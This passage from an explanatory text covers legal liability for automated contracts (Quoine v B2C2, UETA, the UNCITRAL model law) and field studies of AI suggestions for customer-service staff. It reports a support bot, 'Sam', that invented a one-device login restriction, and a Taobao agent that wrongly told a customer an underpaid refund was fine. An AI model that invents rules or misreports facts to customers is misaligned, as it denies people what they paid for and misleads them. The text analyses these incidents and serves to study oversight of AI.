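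4. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. When it had too little to work with, it used a fallback price that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. That price was 10 bitcoins for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04.
5. The exchange matched the two sides in 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoins for 309.25 ether, which would have fetched about 12 bitcoins at the market price.

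Pulsar's side of the trades came to about 3,000 bitcoins, but it owned only about 13.5. The exchange did not check whether a customer could pay for a forced purchase.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it. Quoine's main remaining argument relied on the legal doctrine of mistake.

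A contract between people can fail if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. If a seller quotes a price per pound but plainly means per piece, a buyer who realises this cannot insist on the lower price. In Singapore, a court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know about the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew, and nobody had known about these 13 trades.

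The Singapore Court of Appeal therefore asked what the programmer, Boonen, knew. Both programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so their behaviour could be traced to whoever wrote them. The four judges in the majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. They considered anything he learned up to the time of the trades. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual market conditions. He had thought a trade at that price unlikely, and he knew nothing about Quoter's failure.

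The majority also held that Pulsar and Tomita had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. The programs had arrived at the prices as they were supposed to. The borrowers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

Quoine had proposed a different test, which asked whether the parties would have agreed to the deal if they had met on a trading floor just before it. The majority called this artificial. The parties had chosen to trade by program and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so the judges refused to give them "another last look at the proposed terms". A company that wants a person to approve its contracts has to arrange that beforehand.

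### The dissent, and what a person would have seen

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought it anything other than a serious error. Boonen had provided direct evidence on this point at 6.15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine's support team under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the majority's approach required Boonen to know in advance that every possible trade at his fallback price must be a mistake, which almost amounts to requiring him to predict the future. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

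The majority read the email differently. They said it showed what Boonen thought after the trades, when it was too late to matter, and that he was unlikely to have raised the alarm if he had planned to exploit such a mistake. Two commentators, Low and Mik, had objected to the trial judge's similar reasoning. They argued that people who contract by program never know about a particular mistake when it happens, so the law of mistake would never apply to them. The majority replied that the programmer only needs to have had the *type* of mistake in mind, and that a person who learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot claim ignorance.

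Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, but it is harder to apply once the assets have been resold. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges. Nobody in the case argued that this should prevent the cancellation, but in another case an innocent buyer might have a strong objection. Mance accepted that a court could refuse to undo a contract for that reason.

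Oddly, the majority's rule could leave a company worse off for keeping a person in the loop. If a B2C2 employee had noticed the broken prices on the evening of 19 April and let the program carry on to profit from them, the court would have counted that knowledge against B2C2. Because nobody was watching, B2C2 kept its claim to the bitcoins. However, an honest employee who was watching would have had the chance to stop the trades.

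B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so that employee could have compared 10 with 0.04 and seen that something was wrong. But the timing of the software's request for approval would have mattered a great deal. According to Mance, B2C2's program regularly posted offers at its fallback prices, and in normal conditions other traders ignored them. The price was alarming only once somebody accepted it, so an employee who had to approve each offer would have got used to seeing a price of 10 and approved it.

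The reasoning also fits language models poorly because a model can produce a promise that nobody planned. The programmer's intentions therefore explain much less about that promise than Boonen's intentions did about his fallback price.

### Who answers for an automated promise

The rulings in both cases fit a general rule that a company is responsible for the commitments its software makes. In the United States, much of the relevant law is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which is that state's version of the central rule, two companies' programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program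 can also make a contract with a person who knows, or has reason to know, that their own action will cause the program to complete the deal.

Under the Act, a program is a tool, and its actions count as those of the person or company that uses it. A shop therefore cannot escape a sale merely because no employee saw the order. Whether a particular chat message is a binding offer, and on what terms, still depends on ordinary contract law.

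The Act gives more protection to customers who make mistakes than to companies whose programs make errors. Suppose a customer means to order one lamp from an automated shop but types 11. If the shop gave her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel, as long as she tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps and has not benefited from them. If the site showed her a confirmation screen first, she loses this special right. The Act gives no such right to a shop whose program offers the wrong price, so the shop has to rely on the general law of mistake.

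Internationally, the main text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. The version that UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for legislators covers deterministic programs and also those whose output varies, which includes language models. Its main rules are these:

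- A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it (article 5).
- If the parties have not agreed on another procedure, an action by an automated system belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected (article 7).
- Using an automated system does not in itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law (article 10).

UNCITRAL's guide separates the question of whose action it was from the question of who has to pay. Article 7 covers only the first, and a country's other laws cover the second. A shop that rents its chatbot from a software vendor would normally be the user, so the chatbot's promises would count as the shop's, though the shop might have a separate claim against the vendor. Other laws, such as some data protection and AI laws, can still require a person to take part.

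Under an optional article 8, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if the company using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the company did not expect it. If the lamp shop's chatbot offers $8,000 for the broken $80 lamp, the customer should know that this is a mistake, and the shop would probably not have to pay. It is less certain that the shop "could not reasonably have expected" the offer, since everyone who deploys a language model now knows that it sometimes produces nonsense, and a customer's lawyer would surely point this out.

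Suppose instead that the chatbot offers an $80 refund to someone who wrote on day 20, although the policy allows 14 days. The customer has no reason to doubt the offer, so article 8 does not protect the shop. The article therefore covers absurd errors, which any employee or a simple spending limit would also have caught. Plausible errors like the one in Moffatt's case are harder for everyone to spot, and the company has to pay for them.

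Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not adopted as of the May 2026 version. Quoine's experience shows why such terms are worth having. The company had written a clause about abnormal prices but lost the benefit of it by putting it in a risk notice on its website.

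### The support bot that invented a rule

An automated mistake can do harm whether or not it binds the company. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming assistant, found that the software logged them out when they switched between devices. One wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam". According to eWeek, the reply called a limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". Fortune reported that Sam was an AI-powered bot and that no such policy existed.

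The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others took it as official confirmation that the rules had changed. Many programmers work on several machines, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative replied three hours later that the company had no such policy and the answer had come from a bot. Michael Truell, a Cursor founder, later apologised. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* lists the case as an invented login policy that reportedly led to cancellations.

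Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which had offered customers something they were not entitled to, Cursor's bot cited a nonexistent policy that denied customers something they had paid for. The policy did harm when people believed it, but nobody needed a tribunal to hold Cursor to it, because nobody wanted it to be real.

The representative's flat denial suggests that somebody at the company could have stopped the email, but it is less clear that the employee on duty would have. Air Canada's staff could check the chatbot's answer against a written policy, whereas someone reviewing Sam's email would have had to know that no such policy existed, which is harder to look up. The invented rule also explained a real problem customers were having, so a new employee might have assumed it had just been introduced.

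The list of remedies for the broken lamp had a column for the policy clause behind each option, which would have helped here too. If the software cannot find a clause that supports a reply, it can hold the reply for an employee. The software would have to look up the clause itself rather than rely on the model, which could invent a clause number along with the policy.

### The cost of reading everything

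Reading every output before it takes effect is worth the money when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

As before, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the employee catches. *L* is the company's loss from one uncaught error, and *c* is the cost of reading one output. For simplicity, the formula leaves out correct outputs that the employee spoils.

For Air Canada, *L* was $812, not counting staff time and bad publicity. If an employee costs $30 an hour, takes a minute to read each answer and catches 60% of the errors, then *c* is $0.50, and checking saves money only if at least one answer in about 970 contains a mistake this expensive. An airline with 100,000 chats a year would spend $50,000 on reading them, about the cost of 60 awards like Moffatt's. A company that looks only at its own costs might reasonably decide to pay the occasional claim instead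 of checking every answer.

This calculation leaves out most of the people who are harmed. Few customers would spend over a year pursuing $650, and those who give up cost the airline nothing. Including their losses makes *L* larger and checking more worthwhile.

Checking only the answers that matter would also be much cheaper. If 2% of the chats concern refunds and special fares, an employee can read them all for $1,000 a year. If the chatbot was using a stored answer, somebody could have compared it with the policy page once and corrected it for every later customer. A language model that writes each answer afresh is harder to fix, because the next customer may get a different mistake.

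The main obstacle to having people check every offer on Quoine's exchange would have been time. A program that posts one new offer a second produces 86,400 a day. At a minute each, reading them would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts, and the market would have moved before they approved anything. Holding only trades priced, say, more than ten times higher or lower than the last one would be far more practical. On the night of 19 April, that would have left 13 trades to check, which would have taken about a quarter of an hour.

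Even then, Quoine may not have needed a person. A rule that customers cannot spend bitcoins they do not have would have automatically prevented nearly all of Pulsar's loss, and a working alert would have given Quoine six days to repair Quoter. Unlike these safeguards, an employee could judge whether an extreme price comes from a broken feed or a real crash. But in a real crash, an exchange that waits until morning for that judgement may lose the money it has lent.

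For a company in Cursor's position, the difficulty is that *L* varies so much. Suppose it receives 1,000 support emails a day and an employee needs two minutes to check each answer. Checking them all takes about 33 hours, or $1,000 a day at the same wage. If a subscription brings in $240 a year, the checking has to save just over four subscriptions a day to pay for itself. Most wrong answers would annoy one customer and cost far less than that, but one that reaches Reddit may lose the company hundreds of subscriptions in an afternoon. The only advance sign that Sam's email might be such an answer was that it announced a policy nobody had written.

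## Suggested replies for help-desk staff at a software company

In late 2020, a large American software company gave its help-desk staff a tool that proposed replies and left them to decide what to send. Air Canada's chatbot and Cursor's support bot, by contrast, wrote to customers directly. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) uses data on 5,172 of the company's support staff to measure the tool's effect. The company sells software to small businesses, whose owners write in when they can't log in or run their payroll. A chat takes about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what is wrong. Most of the staff work in the Philippines.

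### What appeared on the screen

The tool used GPT-3, a 2020 language model far weaker than today's. Its supplier trained the model further on customer-service chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the employee had solved the problem and how long it took. The supplier also marked the chats of employees whom the software company rated as top performers. The model could therefore learn habits that nobody had written down, such as asking more questions before diagnosing a problem. The supplier then trained the model again to favour replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical document, and to avoid unprofessional language.

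During a chat, the tool showed the employee suggested replies and links to the company's technical documentation. In an example that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reproduce, a customer has described a problem and the tool suggests two replies. One assures the customer that the employee can help, and the other cheerfully promises a quick fix. The replies differ only in tone, so they are hardly separate options. The links are closer to a real proposal, because each leads to a particular solution that the employee can read before recommending it.

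Customers never saw the tool's output directly. Employees could copy, edit or ignore each suggestion, and the researchers expected this to keep some wrong or irrelevant text from reaching customers. The tool also made no suggestion when it had too little training data for the situation. On a normal day it made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, which filtered out many of its weakest replies before employees saw them.

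### A staggered introduction

The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Each employee first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people ran these sessions. Managers sent members of the same team at different times so that enough staff stayed available for customers. In October 2020, 5% of the average team had the tool, and by January 2021 about 70% did. Eventually 1,636 employees received it, and the data cover about 3 million chats.

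This staggering made a comparison possible. Suppose an employee resolves 2.0 problems an hour in September and 2.5 in December, after getting the tool. Over the same months, colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two changes:

(2.5 − 2.0) − (2.2 − 2.0) = 0.3 problems an hour

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this idea to all the staff at once, adjusting for the month and for how long each person had worked there. The adjustments matter because managers chose who got the tool first and tended to pick people who were already faster. The estimated increase in output is 24% without allowing for differences between employees and 15% with the full adjustments.

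| Measure | Average before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Customers who would recommend the employee, minus those who would not | 80% | −0.12 points (negligible) |

Nearly all of the improvement is in speed. Staff finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at the same time, but the share of problems they solved barely changed. That share is the closest thing to a measure of accuracy in the data, and its estimate is less certain than the others. When the researchers used the date an employee's team first got the tool, instead of the date the employee got it, they found a larger and significant rise in the share of problems solved.

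The company had also run a small randomised pilot in August 2020 with about 50 employees. The researchers could identify only the 22 who received the tool, so they compared these employees with other colleagues instead of the pilot's control group. The effects on output were similar in size to the main results.

### Large gains for beginners, small losses for the best

Employees' gains varied widely around the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked staff by their speed, the share of problems they solved and their customers' ratings in the months before they got the tool. With the tool, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the top fifth resolved no more than before. The top fifth handled slightly more chats, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

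The tool's effect also depended on experience. New staff who had it from the start reached about 2.5 resolved problems an hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. Staff with more than a year in the job showed no measurable gain in problems resolved per hour.

The best employees may not have improved because the model had learned from them and so had little to teach them. That would not explain why their quality declined. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the suggestions may have distracted top performers, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they would otherwise have written a better one. Bonuses may have added to the temptation, since they usually depended on the number of chats per hour and the share resolved. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical employee's pay.

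The loss could also grow over time, because the supplier trains the model on the chats of top performers. If these workers increasingly send the model's suggestions, later versions will have fewer good replies written by people to learn from. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but their data cover only the first months of use.

The tool also helped more with unfamiliar topics. It shortened chats by about 15% on the topics an employee had met least often and by about 10% on the most familiar ones. This makes sense, since even a new employee knows how to reset a password but may never have dealt with a court order to deduct child support from wages. It is also slightly worrying, because employees gain most from suggestions on unfamiliar topics, where they are probably least able to tell whether a suggestion is wrong.

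### How often staff followed the suggestions

Staff followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and the middle half of the staff followed between 23% and 50%. The supplier counted a suggestion as followed if the employee copied it or typed something very similar. People who followed more of the suggestions in their first month also gained more. Output rose by about 10% among the fifth who followed the fewest and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. Following suggestions may have caused the larger gains, or the people who had the most to gain may have chosen to follow more of them.

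The share of suggestions that staff followed rose over time. Employees with more than a year's experience followed 30% at first, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but after five months the two groups had converged. Some of the sceptics probably found the suggestions useful. That explanation fits the most skilled staff less well, since they increased their use as quickly as everyone else even though the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility that staff were relying on the tool too much. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but confirming it would require checking whether the suggestions staff accepted were wrong.

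### What staff had learned when the tool failed

Kaber and Endsley warned that people who mainly approve a computer's actions gradually forget how to do the job themselves. Unplanned outages of the tool made it possible to test this with the software company's staff. In one outage, on 10 September 2020, an engineer at the supplier crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and for a time almost no chats had suggestions. Other outages lasted between a few minutes and a few hours.

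When the tool failed, staff still had shorter chats than before it arrived. If they had merely been copying its suggestions, their chats should have returned to their old length or become longer. Employees who lost the tool a month after getting it were not much faster than they had been originally, but after three months with it they were clearly faster.

When the tool failed, only the staff who had followed many of its suggestions from the start still worked faster than they had before getting it. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. Before the tool, employees got feedback mainly in a short weekly meeting with a manager, who could review only a few chats and often just told them to work faster.

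This is good evidence against the fear that suggestions quickly make staff helpless, but the estimates are imprecise, and tool failures were rare and did not happen at random. Chats during failures were 15% to 25% shorter than before the tool was introduced, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working, which would be odd unless the two sets of chats involved different problems. The researchers also knew only how long the chats during failures lasted, not whether the employee solved the problem, and nobody measured whether staff had become better at spotting a bad suggestion.

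After the tool arrived, less skilled employees began to write chat messages more like those of the most skilled, and staff in general wrote more fluent American English, especially in the Philippines. Both changes could come from learning or from pasting in the model's sentences.

### Politer customers and fewer requests for a manager

The tool made customers friendlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average had been 0.14, and the tool raised it by 0.18, a large change for this data. The employees' tone hardly changed, because almost all of them were already cheerful.

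Customers also asked for a manager less often. The rate gradually fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats to about 4.5%. The data include only these requests, not how many chats a manager took over. The researchers interpreted the fall as a sign that customers had more confidence in the employee. That is plausible, but a fluent, sympathetic reply with a mistake in it could inspire just as much confidence as an accurate one. Fewer new employees left their jobs too, although the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

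### A randomised experiment at a meal-delivery company

In an experiment, an American prepared-meal delivery company randomly assigned the dates on which its chat staff received a similar tool, between 18 January and 29 September 2021. This avoided the problem of managers choosing who went first. Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, analysed 256,934 conversations and found that an employee's experience and earlier speed did not predict their date. All the staff had the tool by the end, so the comparison is always between staff who had it and colleagues who were still waiting for it.

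The supplier had trained its model on more than 3 million customer-service conversations. The tool proposed the next reply or advised on how to respond, and its replies followed a pattern of offering help, apologising, acknowledging the customer's feelings and giving thanks. Zhang and Narayandas report in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* that the company did not tell customers that an AI was involved.

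Staff with the tool replied to each message about 22% faster. Two other statistical methods in the appendices give about 16% and 33%, so the speedup is more certain than its size. Customers also ended their conversations in a better mood. The tool raised the mood score of their last message by 0.45 (maximum 2), after allowing for their mood at the start. Many last messages are just "thank you", so this is a rough measure of whether the company had dealt with the problem.

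New staff again gained more. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the research, the tool would cut a brand-new employee's response time by 70.3%. This figure comes from extending a statistical model to a hypothetical person on their first day. When Zhang and Narayandas split the staff at the median of 190 days in the job, response times fell by about 36% for the newer half and 28% for the others.

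The effect on customers' mood depended on why they had written:

| Reason for writing | Improvement in customer sentiment with the tool |
|---|---|
| To cancel a subscription | 0.41 |
| A question that was not a complaint | 0.41 |
| Other reasons | 0.32 |
| To complain again about the same problem | 0.26 |

One customer wanted to cancel because of dietary restrictions, and the tool suggested a plan with low-fat meals instead of the usual discount. The tool had less room to suggest new remedies for repeat complaints. When another customer kept receiving the wrong meals, the tool traced the mistakes to a newly opened warehouse. The employee could offer credit but could not fix the warehouse, and the customer replied that credit was "not a solution".

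The table's estimate of the improvement in sentiment for repeat complaints is 0.26, about four-fifths of the improvement for "other reasons", and the difference could easily be due to chance. These estimates do not support as strong a contrast as the Harvard Business School AI Institute draws when it says that sentiment "barely improved" in repeat complaints. The warehouse example is convincing without the statistics, because a better reply cannot remove a cause that lies outside the conversation.

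The suggestions could also backfire when the company's chatbot had already failed to understand a customer. If an employee then replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a machine. In these conversations, slower replies improved customers' mood. Staff copied slightly fewer suggestions after a chatbot failure, perhaps because they trusted the tool less or expected customers to trust it less.

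Employees also copied slightly more suggestions word for word as the day went on. After 20 conversations, the share they copied was about one percentage point higher, which Zhang and Narayandas suspect was due to tiredness. The effect is tiny, but it is a warning for anyone who relies on the same employee to catch errors all day.

In daily surveys, staff who worked only on chat were happier with the tool. Those who also answered phones or emails, where the tool was not available, became less happy on those days. The tool made staff less likely to describe themselves as "very happy", and Zhang and Narayandas suggest it may have turned solving people's problems into clicking.

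### No group of customers received the suggestions unread

Both studies compare staff who had suggestions with staff who did not. Neither includes a group of customers who received the model's replies unchecked, so the studies cannot show how many errors the staff prevented. The Harvard Business School AI Institute nevertheless advises executives not to replace their staff entirely, saying that assistance works better than automation alone. The meal-delivery company had an automated chatbot, but the experiment did not vary which customers used it, and those who reached an employee included people the chatbot had not been able to help.

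The studies therefore make only one of the two comparisons needed to show complementarity. On average, staff with the tool did better than staff without it, at least in speed, but we don't know whether they also did better than the tool alone. They probably did better than the 2020 version, since it suggested nothing in about a third of the software company's chats. A current model could draft a reply in almost all of them, so staff would find it much harder to do better than a model whose replies were sent without review.

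Neither study reports the share of drafts that are wrong or the share of those that people catch, and the formula for checking drafts needs both numbers. The 38% of suggestions that staff followed can't be used in place of either. If 10 of every 100 suggestions are wrong, staff who use 38 may have rejected all 10, or they may have chosen by tone and sent about 4 of the wrong ones to customers. They may also have rejected dozens of good suggestions and written equally good replies themselves, which would take extra time but add no errors.

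The outcomes that both companies recorded would miss many of the errors that matter most. About half of the software company's chats concern payroll, taxes or access to accounts. A customer who gets friendly but wrong advice about a tax form may thank the employee and discover the mistake months later. Jake Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot could have scored well on speed, tone and resolution, because the wrong answer he got was quick and clear, and he was glad to have it. Somebody who knows the right answers would have to read a sample of the chats to count such errors.

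## Two experiments at Taobao, with an assistant that proposes and an agent that acts

In 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba tested both a model that drafts messages for its service staff and a model that answers customers itself. It ran both experiments on Taobao, a marketplace with more than 380 million daily users, and chose at random which staff worked with the model. It also tracked the *retrial rate*, the share of customers who come back with the same problem within a set number of days. This rate can reveal some wrong answers that go unnoticed in a quick, friendly chat. It is a rough measure because some customers return only to ask where their refund is, while others give up or never notice a mistake and so do not return. Even without AI, more than a third of Taobao's after-sales chats lead to another contact within three days.

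### A diagnosis and one solution

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied the assistant that drafts messages. Taobao customers with a problem first meet an older chatbot, which chooses from a fixed set of actions. If that fails, they reach an employee, who usually has two or three chats open at once. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, shows the employee one line that identifies the problem, such as a delayed exchange, and another that proposes a solution, such as speeding up the exchange. The employee can send a line with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. This is a single-draft design, since the assistant proposes only one solution.

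The experiment ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024 and involved 5,940 staff with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of them. Ni and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the four weeks before the experiment.

Staff used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats, and in about four-fifths of those they sent it unedited. About 18% of the staff who had the assistant never used it, while 6% used it in every chat. Over the four weeks, staff sent more and more suggestions unedited, but the number they edited did not rise. In a survey five months later, 67% of respondents said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy. But in the experiment's records, each additional open chat slightly lowered the chance that an employee used a suggestion, by 0.6 percentage points.

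### Faster chats and the same number of retrials

Staff with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, which saved about three seconds. Their chats, which averaged nearly eight minutes, became 1.1% shorter. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of 1s and 2s fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35%.

The estimated change in the retrial rate was 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so the assistant probably had at most a tiny effect on how many problems staff solved. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's procedures set what staff may offer, and that the assistant gave them no new remedies or authority. It helped them reach the same remedy sooner and explain it better.

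These are effects of having the assistant, whether or not staff used it. To estimate the effect of using it, Ni and colleagues in essence divide the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused:

0.042 ÷ 0.228 ≈ 0.18 rating points

The calculation assumes that the assistant has no effect on staff who ignore its suggestions. Ni and colleagues checked this assumption and found no significant change in the results of staff who never used the assistant.

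When staff used the assistant, customers wrote shorter messages, replied more often with a brief "yes" or "okay", and sent about one fewer picture for every ten chats. Ni and colleagues interpret this as staff taking a more active part, which is plausible. But when a customer only confirms a diagnosis, the employee has less chance to notice that it is wrong, for example because no photograph shows where the broken lamp is cracked.

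### The weakest and strongest staff

Ni and colleagues divided the staff into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment and estimated the effect of access for each fifth.

| Staff, by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating | Retrials within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | −6.4% | +0.812 | 0.0 points |
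| Second | 25% | −10.4% | +0.185 | −0.1 points |
| Middle | 22% | −10.9% | +0.076 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth | 18% | −7.1% | −0.024 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −3.9% | −0.283 | +0.9 points |

The rating effect for the fourth group could be due to chance, as could every change in retrials except the increase for the highest fifth. The weakest staff's chats also shortened the most, by 5.7%. These staff probably had the most trouble working out what was wrong and what to propose, which the assistant does for them. They used it about twice as often as the strongest staff.

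The rating effects for the lowest and highest fifths may well be too large. Some staff were in those fifths because they had an unlucky or lucky month, and their ratings would have moved back toward the average anyway. Comparing each fifth with control staff from the same fifth would remove this problem, but the published model adjusts only for the employee, the day and a few working conditions, and lists no separate trend for each fifth. The estimates are also close to the raw changes among staff with the assistant, whose average rating rose by 0.80 in the lowest fifth and fell by 0.16 in the highest.

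The implied effects of using a suggestion are also hard to believe. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the two-line suggestions raised ratings for the lowest fifth of staff by 2.1 points. That would take these staff from 2.2 to 4.3, above the 4.0 that the best fifth averaged before the experiment. The average gain of 0.042 for all staff does not have this weakness, because random assignment put lucky and unlucky people in both groups.

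There is better evidence that something went wrong for the strongest staff. Ni and colleagues did not sort people by retrials, so luck is a less likely explanation for the increase in retrials in this group, and most of the extra retrials came within ten minutes of the end of the chat. They suggest that the assistant disrupted how these staff handled several chats at once, making them more inclined to switch to another customer and leaving the first customer waiting longer for the next reply. Among these staff, using suggestions in every chat would increase the time spent away from a given chat by an estimated 27% and total response time by 9%. The delays came in the later stages of the chat, after the assistant had made its suggestions. About half of these staff's switches were to a chat that was just beginning.

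Ni and colleagues say this evidence is consistent with disruption but does not prove it, and the increase in time away is only borderline significant. If disruption did cause the harm, the harm would have occurred even if every suggestion had been correct. A company could then help its best staff more by limiting how many chats they handle at once than by improving the drafts.

### How selectively staff used the suggestions

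One of the researchers, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, had earlier given a simpler explanation, according to Tuck School of Business' *How Gen AI Can Boost Customer Service*. Lu thought the best staff got worse results when they relied on the assistant because its recommendations were less sophisticated than their own. The revised paper finds little support for this. The best staff used the assistant less than the weakest did and were about as selective.

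Ni and colleagues measured selectiveness by checking whether each suggestion's category matched the one that employees must record at the end of each chat, such as refund, exchange or repair. They inferred the suggestion's category from keywords.

| Staff | Used the suggestion when the categories matched | Used it when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |
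| All | 22.8% | 19.1% |

The value of checking drafts depends on how many wrong ones people catch, and these figures are the closest either Taobao experiment comes to measuring that. The results are not encouraging, because staff rejected 81% of the suggestions that did not match but also 77% of those that did. Together with the overall rate of use, the averages imply that about 350 of every 1,000 suggestions did not match. Staff would have used about 215 of the 1,000, including 67 that did not match, so their choices reduced the mismatched share only from about 35% to 31%.

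A mismatch is not necessarily an error. Ni and colleagues counted as mismatches the 7% of suggestions for which the keywords identified no category. They also counted vague suggestions such as "How may I help you?" unless it was the customer's first contact. Customers can also change the subject, and an employee who edits a suggestion may remove the wrong part. Staff may therefore be better at rejecting wrong suggestions than the table indicates. They decided quickly, though, in six to eight seconds on average. The similar gaps are fair evidence that the best staff were no less critical than their colleagues, but they do not show that anyone was good at spotting mistakes.

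### An agent that answers while an employee watches

Alibaba's second experiment gave the model more freedom. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that talks to the customer, identifies the problem and carries out a solution from Alibaba's standard procedures. Alibaba let it handle only standard kinds of request, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. An employee supervised each of these chats while handling other customers as usual.

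The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 with 647 staff, of whom 302 had the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before.

*Escalation*, handing a case from an automated system to a person, could happen in three ways. One program checked for requests the agent could not handle, and another for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted who they were talking to. Either program could transfer the chat to the supervising employee, who could also take over on their own initiative.

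In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The agent apologised, looked at the customer's screenshot and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. An employee took over only after the customer had read this wrong answer. The employee asked for the order number, found a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request and refunded the rest, and the customer thanked them.

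For the standard requests, Wang and colleagues report that chats became 16.8% shorter. That figure is the raw coefficient from a statistical model that uses the logarithm of chat length, so the reduction is actually about 15% (1 − e^−0.168). Ratings fell by 0.412 points, about ten times the gain from the assistant in the first experiment.

Wang and colleagues found no significant change in retrials within seven days, but this result is much less certain than the one for the assistant. They estimated an increase of 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. When they analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

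The agent also affected the chats it did not handle. Staff who had it gave their remaining customers more attention, switching away less often, and their ratings in those chats rose by 0.091 points. Because there were so many of these chats, the average rating across all chats did not fall, and chats overall became about 3% shorter.

### Results by type of escalation

Employees took over nearly two-thirds of the chats that the agent began. To judge how well this worked, Wang and colleagues paired each chat with one that a control employee had handled alone. The paired chats involved the same kind of problem, similar employees, and similar customers whose first messages showed they were about equally upset and in need of urgent help. The table gives the differences within these pairs, with differences in chat length converted into true percentages.

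| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Retrials within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | 21% longer | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Employee took over without a warning | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
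| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |

In the technical escalations, customers waited longer than if an employee had helped them from the start, but they were just as satisfied and no more likely to come back. The handover itself does not seem to annoy people much. But once the software had flagged a customer as upset, the employee usually could not rescue the chat.

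Wang and colleagues focus on these emotional escalations, but when the four groups are weighted by their number of rated chats, the escalations account for only about a quarter of the fall in ratings. The chats that the agent finished alone account for about 60%.

### Why late takeovers failed

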